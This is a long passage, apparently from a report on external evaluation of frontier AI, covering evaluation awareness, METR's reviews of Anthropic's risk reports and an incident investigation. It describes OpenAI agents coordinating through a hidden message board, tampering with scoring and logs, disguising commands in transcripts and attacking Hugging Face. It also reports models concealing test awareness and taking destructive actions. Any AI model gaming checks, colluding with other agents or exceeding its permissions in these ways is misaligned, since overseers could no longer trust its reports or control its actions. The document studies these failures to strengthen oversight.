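Someone reading only the output would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, or about one in seven of the turns with clear evidence. But the internal measurements gave a clear sign in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated its suspicion. If they missed unstated suspicion as often, the true rate would be well above 6.5%, though false alarms could also have inflated that figure.

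Anthropic also suppressed internal directions related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research reports that some forms of misaligned behaviour then became more common. This fits the earlier experiment with o3, in which deleting written remarks about being tested nearly doubled the rate of covert actions. Suppressing a direction can also affect awareness that the model doesn't put into words, which editing the text may leave intact.

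The models may have been behaving well because they recognised a test, but misbehaviour could also have increased because interfering with activations weakens good behaviour in general. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could steer by the same amount in a random direction and check whether misbehaviour rises just as much. The evaluator could also check whether the model's ordinary abilities had suffered.

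The newer method of describing activations in English also indicates that models are sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method does not raise false alarms everywhere. It could still raise them on benchmark problems, which differ from ordinary chat in many ways besides being tests. Double negatives caused false alarms of this kind in the probes used in the sandbagging game.

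A better check is to change how realistic a test looks while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote inputs in this way, and measured awareness fell. They acknowledge that they cannot check their measurements against the truth, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation.

The problem continued in later models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also used internal analysis to study the model's occasional reckless or destructive actions on a user's behalf. The analysis indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them.

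### Should outsiders get the same tools?

In the Mythos Preview work, the developer chose the directions, suppressed them and judged the results. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should be able to run such tests themselves. In a proposal written with the auditing organisation AVERI, it says that if a company's own evaluation relied on some form of access, outsiders should get equivalent access, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that something else would work as well. For steering, the company would keep the weights but provide an endpoint where outsiders can query the model while the company's software suppresses evaluation awareness.

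Apollo also wants evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators already includes activations and gradients where appropriate.

Apollo evaluates models professionally and would benefit from these rules, but its main argument is sound. If a developer says that its model behaves well even with evaluation awareness suppressed, an outsider who cannot suppress it cannot test the claim. Apollo's claim that activations are harder than outputs to suppress through training is less convincing. It may be true, but research on evading internal detectors suggests that developers and evaluators shouldn't rely on it. As with the chain of thought, an evaluator would need to know whether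 the developer had trained the model against the probe.

Equivalent access would also be insufficient if outside evaluators could use only the company's own steering directions. They could run new scenarios while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, but they would have to trust that the company's direction represented that awareness and little else. To check, they would need activations to build their own direction.

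This work requires specialist skills, because evaluators have to choose a layer, collect suitable examples, find a fair baseline and recognise when a probe has failed. Taylor and colleagues didn't use sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their internal tools several times before their investigator could use it. Using a steerable endpoint takes much less expertise. An evaluator with no background in interpretability could rerun an existing test with the suppression switched on and compare the results.

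## What documents, internal results and staff can reveal

Even evaluators who have a model's weights need documents, logs and people who will answer questions, because the weights don't contain some of the facts that determine how dangerous the model is. They don't show which behaviour the developer rewarded during training, or which tests it ran and then left out of its report. They also don't show how employees use the model, what permissions it has on the company's systems, or how often it has already misbehaved there.

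The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that a test of the model would miss. An evaluator could attack the public product for months and find that its filters worked well, because the failure was in the contractor chats, where the filters weren't running. Only someone with the company's records could have noticed this.

### Four kinds of information

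Charnock and colleagues divide non-public information into four groups and describe three levels of disclosure for each. The table gives the lowest and highest levels. "Dual-use" topics have both harmless and harmful applications. A system prompt is standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

| Information | Question it helps answer | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure |
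|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What dangerous knowledge could the model have learned? | Excluded topics, dual-use topics, the specification of intended behaviour | Exact composition of the data, filtering methods, controlled searches of the data |
| Deployment settings | What can the model do in the form people will use? | System prompt, tools and permissions | Design of the scaffolding, including how it filters outside sources |
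| Internal evaluations | Do the developer's own results support its claims? | Assertions about test runs, including conflicting results | Full reports with methods and thresholds, transcripts of attacks on the model |
| Safeguards | Where might the protections fail? | Lists of safeguards, incident types and known weaknesses | Direct use of the filters, safety training data, rules on employee access |

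The middle level is mostly technical detail and measurements, such as the share of dual-use material in the training data, the sample sizes of internal tests and the error rates of the filters.

This information changes how evaluators interpret their own results. If a model doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, its training data may have lacked the material, or its system prompt may forbid the answer. The first is much more reassuring, since an attacker may be able to get around a system prompt.

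Internal results matter because a developer can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a company tests a model in five configurations, each with an independent 30% chance of producing an alarming score. The company has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one reassuring score it can publish. An evaluator who sees all five scores has an 83% chance of seeing at least one alarming one.

Charnock and colleagues designed these categories for testing dangerous capabilities. The categories include little about how a company uses a model in its own work, beyond rules on employee access and the types of incident it tracks, and they don't include what the developer rewarded or penalised in training. METR has asked developers about both.

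### Asking the developer to confirm

The easiest way to get information is to ask the developer whether certain statements are true. METR did this in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, with what it called an "assurance checklist". METR wrote that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

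METR removed details of the checklist and its exact wording from the public GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions didn't affect its conclusions. Later that year, METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic and published the full list of assumptions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic stated whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explained why, but METR couldn't publish the answers. The table paraphrases the main assumptions and adds why each one matters.

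| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced a capability relevant to the risk | Low scores might hide a skill that further training could restore |
| METR knew of any special tools, settings or methods that improve performance | The company could get more out of the model than METR could |
| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens | The model could plan without writing anything down |
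| METR saw the raw reasoning, and training had not directly rewarded or penalised what it contained | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence |
| Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, despite suitable monitoring | Low scores might be deliberate |

Outsiders would struggle to check most of these by querying the model. The developer can answer without handing over its training methods, so it has less reason to refuse.

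How much a reassuring answer is worth depends on how likely the developer would be to find the problem and disclose it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that training penalised incriminating reasoning. If the developer would discover and admit this 90% of the time, a denial lowers the chance to 2.4%. If it would do so only half the time, a denial lowers the chance only to 11.1%.

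Anthropic made a mistake of this kind when it told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Since Anthropic found and reported the problem itself, the first answer looks like an honest error. METR probably would not have learned of it without asking for details.

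The wording of a question also affects how much the answer reveals. Several items asked whether Anthropic knew of a problem, and a company that had never looked for one could truthfully answer no. To guard against this in the item on sandbagging, METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It then sought interviews with staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review was published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose answers were not substantially inconsistent with the company's. The interview was a useful check on the topics that employee knew about, but it is too little to support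 the whole checklist.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

The checklist was part of a larger review. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or leaving backdoors in code. Anthropic supported its argument with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

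METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, which people already had experience with. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would produce the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The public report mentions the estimate but omits the figure. METR thought the redaction was reasonable, but it could not directly verify the estimate.

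The information about training pressure weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would need a strategy to hide dangerous motives and was unlikely to devise one without writing it down. METR replied that a model might not need a strategy to leave a motive unmentioned, because reinforcement learning could teach it to do so directly, especially if training had penalised incriminating reasoning. Anthropic's non-public answers indicated that training had done this to a limited extent. For similar reasons, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its alignment tests.

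METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities. The review also led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms, the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, after examining its section on automated research. In about five pages, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic focused on AI research because it understood that field best, and treated it as an early sign of what models could do elsewhere.

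Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule out dangerous abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

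METR had access to the questionnaire and found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might encourage answers that understated the model's abilities.

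Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly, but asking only the people who gave worrying answers to reconsider can bias a survey, because it would miss any of the other 11 who had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

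One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, and prepared a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. The error came to light in correspondence, and a reader of the public report could not have found it.

The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been randomly selected from staff and had all chosen the lowest answer, up to 17% of employees could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would still rely on people to judge how AI affects their work, and METR's own research on programmers had made it doubt that they can do so accurately.

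METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. Progress could speed up enormously, and create the same dangers, without research being fully automated. For example, AI systems might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) had also written that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use.

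Evidence from public use can reasonably support a claim about a released model, but it does not exist before release, when the developer is deciding whether to release the model. It also never exists for models that a company uses only internally. METR's agreement extended only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and it specified that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. METR did not examine the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It also did not deeply investigate whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose which model versions it could access and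 to state publicly when that access was insufficient. This lets readers tell whether a reviewer looked for a danger and found nothing or was unable to look properly.

Companies do not always commission such reviews. Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

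### An assessment of four companies

A reviewer of a company's argument starts with the risks and evidence the company chose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators instead chose the question and built their own case. They asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

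The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies could redact information or leave the pilot silently, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

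METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent can take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Outsiders can estimate means by testing a model, and can learn something about motive from its behaviour and reasoning. But opportunity depends on facts about the company, such as which agents it monitors and what its agents have permission to change.

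METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but it did not think they had the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

Even this conclusion, hedged with "plausibly," would have been hard to reach from public information, because it concerned internal models and monitoring. METR examined the companies at one point in time instead of waiting for a release, so it could include models that no customer had used. METR also reused the questions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

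METR had more direct evidence about opportunity at Anthropic than at the other companies. It had attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents in a red-teaming exercise, published in March, and it used those findings in the risk report. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately, and METR hoped to arrange similar ones elsewhere. For the other companies, it had to rely more on what they told it about their monitoring. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't easily tell which had the weakest protection.

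### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They worked at OpenAI for six days and interviewed nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

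*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some had impossible tasks, because the benchmark asked them to exploit weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. One agent began leaving messages there in the names of folders it created. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

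The records suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, although someone who saw only the intrusion could easily have assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of data they had to submit as proof of success. But they believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to replace the target programs, alter their logs or tamper with the scoring. This work led to the attack. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

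The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The message board showed that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and that others took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. An evaluator testing one agent at a time would have seen none of this. Outsiders also could not have tested most of the attackers beforehand, because about 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

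### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI staff assembled the data. Their first selection contained about 285 transcripts, which they had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, including some the investigators already had.

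Wijk and colleagues then checked how complete the new set was. They chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because the transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained slightly more than 90% of the activity.

This check is good at detecting large omissions. If OpenAI had left out agents responsible for a tenth of the messages, the chance that a random sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs would be about one in 38,000. The check is much weaker for small omissions. If the missing agents were responsible for 1% of the messages, the sample would miss them 37% of the time. The check would also fail if someone had removed the same agents from both sets of records, and both sets came from OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts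 were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

The agents might also have altered the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command by making the record show a different one. The successful examples the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments. They found no case of an agent editing its transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI had reported that by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a system running the package store. The company copied the message board the next day, so agents could have changed messages before then.

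The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made several mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials and described a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as innocent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

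OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but investigating this was also out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause, and it acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

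Finding the cause would require different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of an AI financial adviser that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using it can search its logs, prompts and records of the adviser's actions for signs of tampering. Only the developer can examine the weights and training data to check whether poisoned examples caused the behaviour. A regulator who has only inputs and outputs must infer the cause from further tests, with much less confidence. Wijk and colleagues had roughly the firm's level of access, so they could explain how the agents had organised the attack and what reasons the agents had given, but not how training had made them willing to do it.

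### Checking what the developer provides

The developer usually supplies most of the non-public evidence, whether evaluators ask for assurances, review an argument or make their own assessment. Evaluators can ask for more, but they may not know what other evidence exists. METR knew to ask about training pressure because researchers had already written about it. Evaluators might leave a danger off their questionnaires if nobody outside the company had thought of it.

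Evaluators can get some protection by comparing sources that would be hard to falsify together. Wijk and colleagues compared messages with transcripts, and METR tried to compare Anthropic's written answers with what employees said in private. Evaluators can also give more weight to answers that count against the developer. A company has an obvious motive to deny training a model to conceal its reasoning, but little reason to admit it falsely.

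These checks are better at finding mistakes than lies. By questioning Anthropic, METR found an inaccurate answer about training and a miscounted survey response, but in both cases Anthropic supplied the information that exposed the error. A developer determined to mislead could have withheld it. Deception would be harder if evaluators could search the company's records themselves and choose which employees to question, because the developer would then have to keep a problem out of its records and hide it from its staff, as well as omit it from its answers.

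## One question at two depths of access: METR and Anthropic in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, METR published two assessments of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It based the first mainly on queries to a model and the second on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The question matters for safety because, if AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone is ready for them.

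### Ten business days and five tasks

METR published the first assessment on 22 September, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the assessment as a partnership with the developer. METR worked mainly through an API, which lets programmers send queries to a model. It had 10 business days and used five tasks.

Tests like these measure what a model can do, which is only indirectly related to the pace of research at a company. A model that could do a researcher's whole job unaided would almost certainly speed up research, but one that failed the tests might too, if researchers used it as an assistant. An evaluator with only API access can't see how many employees use the model, what they use it for, or how quickly its successors are improving.

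Five tasks are also a very small sample. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeded on all five could still have a true success rate of only 55% on tasks of that kind, and a model that failed all five could have one as high as 45%. METR's standard suite of coding tasks would not have answered the question either, because it had become almost too easy to measure the strongest models.

Anthropic had its own estimate at the time. In the system card for Opus 5.5, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi's newsletter. Nobody could have derived or checked that number with five tasks.

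### Eleven weeks with company data

METR had already begun the second assessment when it published the first. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficiently it trained and ran its models. METR also saw headcounts, how much code staff and AI agents produced, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR interviewed about 15 key employees. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR acknowledging that Anthropic shared more than the two had first planned.

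Anthropic still withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback on its work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this acceleration than they did, which made their help very useful but their work hard to check.

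| | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Main subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | The pace of Anthropic's progress, including unreleased models |
| Access | Mainly an API | Internal data, documents and staff |
| Time | 10 business days | 12 August to 29 October |
| Main evidence | Five tasks | Index scores over several years, compute figures, about 15 interviews |

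### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a common form of the method, a model with ability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

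score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

If ability and difficulty are equal, the expected score is 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) is 4, the expected score is 98%, and further gains in ability barely change it. The index therefore needs a supply of hard benchmarks, but the models don't all have to be tested on the same ones.

To detect acceleration, researchers plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

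The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on where the lines meet. When Anthropic analysed its scores up to Claude Mythos Preview, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an acceleration of 1.86, while placing it at Opus 4.6 gave 4.28. Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos Preview, so one strong model could make the second line very steep. Having more models after the break makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them, and in the autumn of 2026 some of those models existed only inside Anthropic.

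### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training finished in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4.

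The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, and the confidence interval includes both. The unreleased models mattered more for interpreting the trend. Zvi argues that their scores rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, which someone who looked only at public models could still defend. The difference matters greatly because a single jump puts a company ahead of its old trend once, while growth at 1.9 times the old rate puts it almost another 11 months ahead every year.

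The internal evidence also changed METR's expectations. METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growth in compute. After reviewing the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreement remained. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

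The range from 1.3 to 3 is wider than the interval around 1.9, which describes the uncertainty in the growth of index scores. The range is the team's judgement about the company's actual progress, and it accounts for other evidence and doubts about the index.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Scores could have risen faster for reasons other than AI use. Anthropic might have been increasing its training compute faster than before, and an outsider could only have guessed whether it was. After seeing the company's figures, METR was confident that this was not the explanation. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though Infobae notes that METR considered that number very uncertain. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

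The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's research. If the company now progresses twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's contribution it would progress at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making it about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

Employees gave much higher numbers for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company.

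A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

If *f* is 55% and *s* is 6, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling *s* to 12 raises the overall speedup only to about 2. Self-reported productivity could therefore double while the company's progress hardly changed. As *s* rises, the pace depends increasingly on the work that AI can't speed up, which might include waiting for a long training run.

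For this reason, METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. A team with the same permissions but only two weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

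In interviews, employees told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people, not from AI doing research autonomously. They also described signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. A test of whether a model can replace a researcher could entirely miss the speedup from assistance. METR had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report.

### The August risk report

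Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The Next Web reports that it covered the period up to 15 July and disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but it was less confident because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

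Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR also reviewed this report, with access to a private version and other non-public data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger does arise. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

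This review is in some ways a better test of the value of inside information than the comparison between METR's two assessments. METR and the public were reading about the same company and period, and METR could see where the public version gave the wrong impression. The test is imperfect because METR was also studying newer internal data, which could have made the trend in July easier to recognise.

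Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" in August and METR's "around twice" in November do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. On METR's central estimates, AI alone would account for a speedup of 1.7 times, as calculated above. But those estimates are rough, and METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

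The exact figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automating research could plausibly explain the increase. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

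Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had already done so. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable given METR's overall estimate of about two, but the benchmark evidence doesn't settle the question, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of the threshold.

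### What else differed between the two assessments

Access does not explain every difference between METR's September and November findings. The second assessment lasted 57 weekdays, almost six times as long as the first. METR also covered later models and examined how fast a company was progressing, which no amount of access to Opus 5.5 alone could have shown. And METR had already been working inside Anthropic for almost six weeks when it published the first assessment, so the September findings are not a clean baseline for judging the effect of access.

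A fairer experiment would give two teams the same question, deadline and models, and let only one see the company's data. Without such an experiment, the strongest evidence that access mattered is that METR needed the scores of unreleased models to extend the trend and figures on computing power to rule out one explanation for it.

Deeper access also did not remove doubts about the index. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index favours tasks that software or a language model can grade, and that progress on those may be faster than on "messy" work whose goals are harder to define. If half of useful progress is on messy tasks, and the pace on those tasks has not changed, averaging the two halves would reduce an acceleration of 1.9 to 1.45.

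The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the 2023 to 2025 rate, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, further automation could speed up progress more, and the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects. With internal access, METR could see these possibilities better but could not measure them precisely.

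### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

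The redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its detailed description of the data it had received. They also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

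Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

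The roadmap argument is partly convincing. If METR had described which uses of AI saved the most research time, competitors could have copied them. The argument is weaker for results that show only the size of an effect, such as how much of the speedup came from AI. Readers can't tell how much of each kind of information Anthropic removed. Anthropic also had financial reasons to control what outsiders learned about its research, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

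Readers of the public report can see how the internal models' index scores compare with the earlier trend and question METR's choice of starting date. They can't test the unreleased models or run most of the benchmarks behind the scores. For the role of compute, the share due to AI and the absence of bottlenecks, they depend mostly on METR's reading of evidence they can't examine. Many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them, so another qualified team might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

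thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and supported a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report. McCandlish presented the work as an example of why outside evaluators are valuable, while noting that it was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, under which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal systems.

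He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy. More detail on bottlenecks would be especially useful, because METR changed its mind about them during the assessment and METR's forecast of further acceleration depends on them.

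## Time and computing power

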